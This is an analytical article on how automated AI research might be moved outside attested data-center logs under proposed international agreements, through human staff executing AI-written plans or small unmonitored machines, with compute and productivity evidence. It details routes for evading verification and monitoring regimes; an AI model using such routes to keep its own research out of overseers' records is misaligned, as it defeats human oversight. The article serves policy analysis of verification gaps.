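# Moving automated AI research off the record: human staff and small offline machines as ways around attested logging

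## What would the logs record, and how could research leave them?

Automated AI research uses AI agents to do the work of AI researchers, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and calls tools, such as a code editor or a program that schedules jobs on a cluster. Several proposed international agreements would limit or slow this research, and would check compliance partly through records of what happens inside data centers. These records are called attested logs if cryptography lets an outside inspector detect any deletion or alteration. Attested logs cover only the machines that carry the logging equipment, but research also happens in people's heads, on paper and on other computers. No agreement of this kind is in force, so any estimate of how much research the logs would miss has to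 rely on draft texts, hardware designs and what is known about how AI research gets done.

### The research cycle and the case for limiting it

AI research mostly repeats one sequence, the research cycle. A researcher chooses an idea, designs a test, codes it, runs it, analyzes the result and decides what to do next. Suppose the idea is that a model will learn faster if its training data are in a different order. The test might be two small training runs that differ only in the order of the data. Writing the code takes an afternoon, the runs take a night on a handful of chips, and the analysis consists of comparing two curves. The researcher then decides whether the new order is worth testing at ten times the size.

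The US think tank IFP divides the skills needed to automate AI research into software engineering (writing code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth trying). The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled roughly every seven months. The evidence on taste is less clear, though IFP sees signs of fast improvement there too. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028, and the research organization METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is unclear whether partial automation has already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trendline, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

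The case for limits rests on what faster progress could lead to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could. IFP adds that new offensive capabilities, in biology for instance, might arrive before anyone has defenses ready. It also says that models might improve faster than the systems their developers use to monitor and control them, and that a company whose internal models pulled far ahead of everyone else's would hold a great deal of power. IFP concedes that existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate.

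Politicians and AI companies have moved only partway toward the idea of limits. The July 2026 statement that Nolan reported, signed by Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among others, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In September, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a broader bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and make it US policy to pursue international agreements against it. Neither is law. Also in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to *US, China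 agree on AI incident channel* (2026), but their presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

### How an attested log works

Suppose an agent in a monitored data center opens a training script, changes four lines and submits it to the cluster. Before any cryptography is applied, someone has to decide which of these actions the log must cover. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines this with a rule D that selects the actions to account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launching of sub-agents. For every executed action x with D(x) = 1, the log must contain an entry that ties together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, can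 later deny or alter any of these without a checker rejecting the log and locating the altered entry.

A hash chain is one common way to get this property. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and finding a second file that gives the same string is practically impossible. The logging system hashes each entry together with the hash before it. If e(k) is the k-th entry and H is the hash function, then

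h(k) = H(e(k), h(k−1)).

An operator who quietly rewrites entry 40 therefore changes the hash of entry 40 and every hash after it.

An operator who controls the whole log could still rewrite entry 40 and recompute the rest of the chain. So the system also signs the entries with a key the operator cannot access, and sends hashes to an outside party. The key is usually kept in trusted hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the trusted execution environment, an isolated region of a processor that protects both the code running in it and the data. The environment also supports remote attestation, which gives a remote checker cryptographic proof that the machine is running specific, unmodified code. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies these ideas to complete agent sessions. It signs each session, adds a timestamp from a trusted service and records the result in a Merkle log, a tree of hashes that lets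 a checker confirm that a record is in the log without reading the others.

The inspector then needs a way to check records without carrying off the developer's secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every wire between a data center and the outside world. The taps hash all traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The developer stores the traffic itself. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation and reports whether it matches what the developer declared. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

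1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data center handles. If only one in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to about 27%, and raising it back to 96% would take about 32,000 checks.

Many of the components already exist. Companies use tamper-evident logs for software supply chains, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adapts them to corporate audits of AI agents. Logging is harder under a treaty between rivals, since each side must assume that the other may have tampered with the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design avoids this problem by using passive optical splitters, which let each side watch the other's equipment without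 being able to interfere with it. Nobody has yet validated the full setup in practice.

### What the log proves

A sound log proves that a given record existed by a given time, that nobody has changed it since, and that it came from a particular agent at a particular point in a session. Random checks and re-runs add evidence that the declared work is the work the chips did. In a data center full of agents, an inspector could follow a line of research from the first suggestion to the final result, in more detail than human laboratory notebooks offer.

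The log does not establish whether the work was allowed. Cankaya and colleagues leave that to a separate, later stage, in which a person or a program would have to compare the records with the rules. The log also lacks any actions that D left out. Most importantly, even a perfect log of a data center contains nothing about work done elsewhere, such as in an office across the road. Cankaya and colleagues put the problem of undeclared computers "fully outside of the scope", and their design also assumes that somebody is physically watching the building to make sure no other wire leaves it.

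### Two proposals

How much the gap matters depends on what an agreement restricts, and the two most detailed proposals restrict quite different things.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits on training are set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about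 4 × 10^24. The coalition would also locate AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* why the draft restricts research as well as training. Progress in AI comes from computing power, data and algorithms. If only computing power is limited, better algorithms and data will keep making models more capable within that limit. Research likely to advance frontier capabilities would therefore become illegal, along with research that would undermine verification, such as methods for training a model across scattered computers. Scher leaves open exactly where to draw the line.

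In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario written as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but let research continue at a controlled pace. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) outlines the mechanism. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones (98.5%, by the project's estimate) and move them into licensed data centers, or "whitesites", that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together.

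Plan A's other main element is total research transparency. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes this roughly as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. Model weights and some sensitive data would stay closed. Agents that do AI research would work inside special research data centers, where a database would store code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. A public record would cover researchers' interactions with the cluster. The author calls this "a very tall order" because companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author thinks a more limited regime built on outside auditors is more likely.

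Under MIRI's plan, a record of an agent developing a better training algorithm would itself be evidence of a violation. Under Plan A, the same record would be ordinary, and inspectors would have to determine whether the work stays within the agreed limits and whether the record is complete. Completeness is much harder to determine from the log alone.

### Two ways off the log

Off-log work is any research step done by people or machines whose activity no attested log covers. It can take many forms, two of which need very little equipment.

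One is the staff route, in which a logged agent writes a plan and people carry it out. At a hypothetical company whose agents all run under full logging, a manager asks an agent to review a quarter's training results. The agent's report ends with a ranked list of experiments, each with a design and a predicted outcome. The log contains the full report. Six engineers then write the code for the experiments themselves. This is slower than having the agent do it, but their work produces no log entry until one of the experiments needs a monitored chip.

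The other, the small-machine route, moves the important reasoning to a small unattested machine, meaning a laptop, a workstation or a cluster of a few chips outside the monitoring system. Suppose a researcher at the same company runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, on a workstation in her office. Overnight the model works through the results of a failed experiment and suggests a different training method. In the morning she submits a run that uses it. The log records the run in full but none of the reasoning that led to it.

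The staff route leaves the plan in the log but keeps the work that followed out of it. With the small-machine route, the inspector may see only the experiments, with no record of where the good ideas behind them came from.

Using human staff or small offline machines differs from building a hidden data center, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge for verification. A hidden data center with enough chips can run both the agents and the experiments, so its owner doesn't need the monitored cluster. But data centers and chips are also the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, which intelligence agencies can look for. Engineers and workstations are already everywhere for innocent reasons, but a project that relies on them still needs monitored chips for anything a small machine cannot run.

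Whether the staff route would break the rules depends on how negotiators write them. The MIRI draft bans certain research whoever does it, so engineers who carry out an agent's forbidden plan by hand violate it. An agreement that limited only *automated* research might let the same engineers do this legally, while their employer kept much of the benefit of the agent's thinking. Closing that loophole means monitoring people, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring of humans raises more legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of AI systems. A regime could well end up with much better records of the machines than of the staff.

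### Who might try it

Scher, whose paper catalogs 28 possible verification mechanisms, considers three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project, something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which is highly competent at security, may own secret data centers and may be unknown to the inspectors. The second is established AI companies, which are known to the inspectors, very good at AI development and generally law-abiding; Scher's examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek. The third is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, perhaps driven by ideology, who would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach to AI.

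Attested logs affect the company most directly, because it has declared its data centers and accepted the logging equipment. It is also the violator best placed to use the staff route, since it already employs the engineers and has a lawful reason to run the agents. A covert state project could use either route to supplement a secret data center, or to manage with a smaller one. The academics have little besides small machines and may never use a logged system.

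Automation changes what each route requires. Scher argues that while AI systems cannot yet do research themselves, a violator needs both computing power and human experts, and that few people can advance the frontier, plausibly tens of thousands worldwide. Once AI systems are good enough, a violator needs only computing power. The small-machine route benefits from this change if a capable enough model fits on the machine. The staff route partly reverses it, because each step moved from an agent to an engineer again requires one of the scarce people who can do the work and keep quiet about it.

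## Which steps of AI research need a monitored data center?

Both routes work only for research steps that do not need a large cluster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work much as IFP does, between research scientists, who choose and interpret experiments, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs and assemble datasets. Most of this is thinking and typing. Chips are needed to run experiments, and also when an AI agent does the thinking, because the agent runs on chips. Scher notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

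The table follows the research cycle and adds the steps that turn a promising idea into a finished model.

| Step | What it mainly consumes | Can it happen outside a monitored data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading earlier work and choosing an idea | Reasoning | Yes |
| Designing the test | Reasoning | Yes |
| Writing and debugging code | Reasoning, human time | Yes, except code for large clusters, which needs trials on many chips |
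| Collecting, filtering and generating data | Human time, some chips | In part |
| Small test runs | A few chips for hours or weeks | Yes |
| Analyzing results and deciding what to do next | Reasoning | Yes |
| Testing at larger scale and combining improvements | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Mostly no |
| Final training run of a frontier model | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for months | No |

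### How much computing an innovation takes

How much AI research can be done on small machines depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small test runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied this question using the papers behind two well-documented open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft treaty.

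Barnett cataloged 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a language model learns to predict text. He counted an innovation only if the developers had used it in one of the two models or in the earlier versions they built on. For each one, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the hardware's capacity in operations per second. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

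Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 OpenAI model), about 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scher adds that eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns but few enough to be effectively undetectable.

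The time an experiment takes is easy to estimate. If it needs F operations, and n chips each have a peak speed of r operations per second and reach a fraction u of that peak, it takes

t = F / (n × r × u).

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. Eight of them running at a third of their peak perform about 2.7 × 10^15 operations per second. The table below applies this rate to four of Barnett's entries and to the training of Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run.

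| Work | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer architecture (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 4 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer (2022) | 6 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only part of the model for each word (2024) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead (2024) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4.6 years |
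| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 6,000 years |

The figure of one half is uncertain because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of the 13 without hardware figures, ten used more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with only two of the other 23.

The cap on total operations can miss research that needs a big cluster. Nine innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic or of spreading it over many chips. A test of such a method can be very short but may still need many chips. One method for splitting up training used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Only about a third of the innovations on Barnett's list fit under both caps.

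Innovations have also come to use more computing. Among those that used a significant amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. Each of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to use about 1,000 H100s if the trend continues.

These figures are for the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Most had plenty of chips and little reason to use less. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and favor ideas that take little compute to test. A patient team could also let its chips run longer. So eight H100s could probably have produced somewhat more of the catalog than his count implies, but more slowly.

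### Why a small test can mislead

A team with eight H100s also has to know whether a result from a small model will hold in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how the value of an innovation changes with the size of the training run. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C / f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as many operations. If f grows with C, a small test understates what the innovation is worth in a large run.

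An earlier estimate found a 22,000-fold total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known innovations on small models and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to a 2023-sized run of about 10^22 FLOP. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes explain 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct.

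The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A small team might still have found the Transformer, which was already well ahead in small tests. Chinchilla scaling would have been harder to find, because the old and new rules were about equally efficient within the range that researchers had originally tested, and their efficiency diverged only in larger runs. The study that established the new rule used about 10^23 FLOP, more than a year of computing on eight H100s. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large models better. A team that could only run small tests would reject those algorithms.

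Small tests can also make a bad idea look good, as the Chinese company MiniMax found with Lightning Attention. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the words before it. In the standard version, full attention, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. In Lightning Attention, it grows only in proportion to the length. MiniMax built models that mixed the two. Sun recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small mixed models did as well as full attention on the benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, the mixed model was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking several facts.

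A likely explanation is that a small model fails such questions whichever kind of attention it has, so the test can't show any difference. Sun adds that as tasks get harder, it takes enormously more computing to get a statistically significant result. MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model. It also tried a different mixture, in which some layers see only a limited window of text. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* says this version tied with full attention on texts of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but scored 72 to full attention's 90 on a test with 128,000. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes the company's next attempt at cheaper attention.

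Researchers can partly protect themselves from misleading small-scale results by testing at several small sizes and looking at the trend. Muon is a recent optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that optimizers of this type trained models 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW, at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The experiments used hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) did not find this decline, reporting that Muon needed 10–15% less data than AdamW across five model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters.

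Fine-tuning a model, that is, training it further for a particular task, also complicates the choice of optimizer. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon gives the better fine-tuned model when there is little pretraining data, and AdamW when there is a lot. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter in models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 in models with 600 million. A team that tried only the smallest model with a moderate amount of data would pick the wrong optimizer for the larger one. But these models are small by industry standards, so a modest cluster was enough to discover the reversal.

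Something similar holds for reinforcement learning, the later phase of training that rewards a model for good answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot, but that fitting a curve to early training results can still identify the methods that scale. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this work took more than 400,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years on eight chips. Anyone can now use the published method with far less compute. Hidden teams would therefore benefit from much of what others have already learned on large clusters.

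### From a promising idea to a finished model

In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Patel interviewed two leaders of Google's Gemini project. Dean said that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the ones that work at medium scale, and then run larger experiments on those that still work. They add a group of the successful ideas to the recipe for the next model. Dean thought it would help to test 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale.

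A test at a thousandth of full scale can still take a lot of computing. If full scale means a run like Grok 4's, a single test would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about six years on eight H100s. All 100,000 tests would use as much computing as 100 full training runs. A hidden team would have to run much smaller tests, whose results would be less informative about a frontier model.

Improvements also interfere with each other. Shazeer said they fail to combine well about half the time. Gundlach and colleagues saw milder interference in their small models, where multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Small tests can therefore catch some conflicts, but only a big run will show whether the improvements work together at full size. Shazeer thought automation would do little to speed up these largest experiments, because a laboratory can run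 only one at a time and then has to work out what went right or wrong.

Barnett counted only the experiments that successful papers reported, so his method misses failed ideas, early exploration and most later validation. Shazeer guessed that even a brilliant researcher's idea that seems certain to work has a 2% chance of working. Taken literally, that means 50 attempts per success. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP, around the middle of Barnett's catalog, takes eight H100s about four days, so 50 would take about seven months, which is slow but feasible. If each attempt used as much compute as DeepSeekMoE, 50 would take about 70 years, although a sensible team would abandon most failures early.

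Company spending also suggests that the published experiments are a small part of the total. The experiments for all 36 innovations total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were about 23% and 12% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Some of this spending was probably wasted, and money only roughly tracks the number of operations performed. Still, companies competing fiercely would be unlikely to spend several times the cost of their final runs on research if a few chips could do the same job.

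A laboratory that has done all this work also knows what failed and how to set up a fair comparison. Wen and colleagues found that tuning a single setting in a widely copied training recipe could make training twice as fast, and that many claimed improvements had looked large only because researchers compared them with a badly tuned baseline. An isolated team could easily make the same mistake, but former employees of a large laboratory would know to avoid it. Borrowed knowledge does not remove the need for experiments, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders but still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

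Barnett's catalog may also underrate work on data, since it has only four entries on data and tokenization (splitting text into units). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might really be better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes experiments that suggest the same, though it calls the simplest reading of them naive. People can write filtering rules anywhere, but they have to train a model to find out whether the filtered data produce a better one, and the result may again depend on the model's size.

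The best argument that small-scale research could go further than it has so far comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). It accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding and gives an extreme version of it, in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. But it also suggests that algorithms may favor large runs *because* developers kept making their runs larger. If an agreement held T down for years, researchers might look for algorithms that suit small runs and find them. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. Nobody has tested this, because the leading companies have never stopped adding chips. If it's right, a long halt would gradually make small hidden clusters more useful.

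### What can move and what has to stay

With the staff route, people can take over reading, planning, coding and analysis, and leave every experiment on the monitored cluster. The small-machine route can also move the first round of tests off it, at least those that fit on about eight H100s. This is enough to produce a list of promising methods, some of which would be real advances, but the team would need to test them at larger scale to know which ones.

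Those tests, the trials of software for large clusters, and the final training run all still need many chips in one place or in a few connected places. Training a model like Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 170,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to research and training. A violator with more modest aims could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP with about 350 H100s in 100 days, or with eight in 12 years. A cluster of 350 H100s is a small data center by today's standards, but it is more than 40 times the size of the cluster that Scher considers effectively undetectable.

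Under Plan A, a company could take an idea from an unmonitored workstation and test it on the licensed cluster as ordinary work, but a violator under MIRI's draft would need a second, secret cluster to test it.

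## How fast is research when people carry out plans written by AI?

In the staff route, an agent still reasons on a logged machine, and people do the rest. At the hypothetical company whose agent produced a ranked list of experiments, an engineer reads the first item, writes the training code by hand and submits a short run. When it crashes, she reads the error message, changes a line and resubmits it. After several rounds she has a result. She can then take it back to the agent and ask for the next plan, or continue on her own judgment.

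An engineer who carries out an AI's plan needs time to read it, write the code and debug it. The AI gets results only when somebody brings them back, often as a summary that leaves out details it could have used. A fully logged agent would write and debug the code itself and receive each error message within seconds.

How much this slows research depends on how long each run takes. Suppose an experiment needs ten rounds of fixing and rerunning before it gives a usable result. An agent takes five minutes for each fix and works around the clock. The engineer takes 90 minutes for each fix and works from nine to five, seven days a week.

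| Length of each run | Agent finishes after | Engineer finishes after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 12 |
| 8 hours | 3.4 days | 9.4 days | 2.8 |
| 7 days | 70 days | 71 days | 1.0 |

The five minutes and the 90 minutes are assumptions, but other plausible values give the same pattern. People fall furthest behind on short tests that use little compute, which make up most of early research. On week-long runs, computing takes most of the time, so it hardly matters whether a person or an agent fixes the code. The table compares one agent with one engineer, but a company can start a hundred more copies of an agent much faster than it can hire another engineer.

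### Reading is a small part of the work

People read much more slowly than AI agents can write. A person who reads 240 words a minute takes in about 320 tokens a minute, or 154,000 in an eight-hour day. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.64 million tokens a day, which would take that person 56 working days to read. At these rates, a thousand people can read about as much as 18 agents write.

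Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, makes the same comparison with faster agents. Ten thousand of them, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time would read about 10^8 words a day, roughly 10,000 times less. At that speed, two agents would write more than the thousand researchers could read.

But Lermen is writing about supervision, and while a supervisor may need to know about anything the agents did, an engineer who carries out a plan can read just the finished plan and skip the abandoned ideas, tool outputs and drafts of code. A plan of 5,000 words takes her 21 minutes to read, even if hundreds of agents worked on it for a week. If the experiment then takes her 100 hours, reading takes up about a third of one percent of the total time.

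So reading speed hardly limits the staff route, and most of the delay comes from implementation and slow feedback. But a short plan leaves out most of the reasons behind it. When something goes wrong, the engineer may not know which details matter and may have to guess or go back and ask.

### What happened when experts carried out a model's ideas

The most direct evidence on how well people can carry out AI plans comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Then 58 reviewers scored the results out of ten. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew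 which ideas were written by AI. Other reviewers had scored the ideas alone in an earlier study.

| Average score | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before execution | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, after execution | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Effectiveness, before execution | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, after execution | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher than the experts' before anyone had tried them, but the scores of the model's ideas fell much more afterward. The experts' ideas then scored slightly higher, though with only 43 projects that lead could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in how far the scores fell. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the methods would work, while those who saw the finished projects could tell that some methods barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run.

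Plans' scores before execution correlated only weakly with their scores afterward, so a team taking the staff route has to try many plans, each of which takes weeks of an expert's time. If one plan in 50 works, as Shazeer's guess implies, each success takes about 5,150 hours at 103 hours per attempt, or roughly two and a half years of one person's work. At that rate, the six engineers at the hypothetical company would find about two real improvements a year. A thousand engineers would find nearly 400, if the agents could supply enough plans of that quality and the cluster had the capacity to test them.

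Those hours are only a rough guide. They include writing a paper, and all the ideas were about prompting (better ways of instructing an existing model), which requires no training runs. A new training method would usually take longer to implement. A team working in its own code would be faster.

The study also shows that people can carry out a model's plans without much trouble. The researchers made about three changes per project, all to experimental details such as the choice of dataset, whether the idea came from a model or a person. The model was worse at judging what was feasible. Six of its ideas called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Only one project failed because the idea was too vague.

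The study probably makes the staff route look worse than it would be now. Its model dates from 2024 and was far weaker than current ones. The rules also stopped the researchers from changing the proposed method, and the model never received the results. Si and colleagues suggest providing them as future work. A company using the staff route would do this from the first week, unless it was worried about what the log would show.

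### What people lose by coding without AI

Engineers who want to keep their work off the log also have to give up the logged coding agents. They could use a model on an unmonitored workstation, but that combines the two routes. METR has run two randomized trials that bear on how much working without agents slows engineers down.

The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), followed 16 experienced developers through 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They could use AI only on tasks chosen at random, and those tasks took 19% longer. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Afterward, they believed that AI had made them 20%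 faster.

Engineers would lose nothing by coding by hand if that result still held, but the trial used tools from the first half of 2025, and its developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, which left the AI little to add. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero.

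The true effect is probably larger, because it was hard to recruit developers willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the trial said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds and are very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

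Other methods give higher but less reliable estimates. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its own technical staff finished the tasks they gave to an agent 1.5 to 13 times as fast in January 2026. It calls this a soft upper bound on the benefit, partly because saving time on some tasks does not make a person's whole output that much more valuable. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

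METR estimates that Anthropic as a whole is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, summarized in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the central figure is right, a company that stopped using AI in its research would slow down by a little under half. It would slow down less if its staff carried out plans written by AI agents.

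People will fare worse in this comparison as automation improves. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and pieced together the phases of automation they expect. In the current phase, AI tools speed up engineers, who still supervise them. Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as much code as they would without AI, though they are probably not eight times as productive. In the last phase, agents complete whole research cycles and get better results without human oversight. Handing the work back to engineers would then lower its quality as well as its speed. The METR trials cannot measure that loss, because they compare a person using AI with the same person working without it, and neither trial included an arm where agents worked in parallel without people.

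### People following AI instructions in a laboratory

Biology offers a cleaner test of how much AI instructions help a person, because the AI cannot do the physical work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

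Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. But those with AI got further on average, and a larger share of them reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only cause of failure. One task began with a choice of materials that required only computation. In the original count, 56 of the 60 participants who reached this choice had made it correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials with the right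 method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about double what the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

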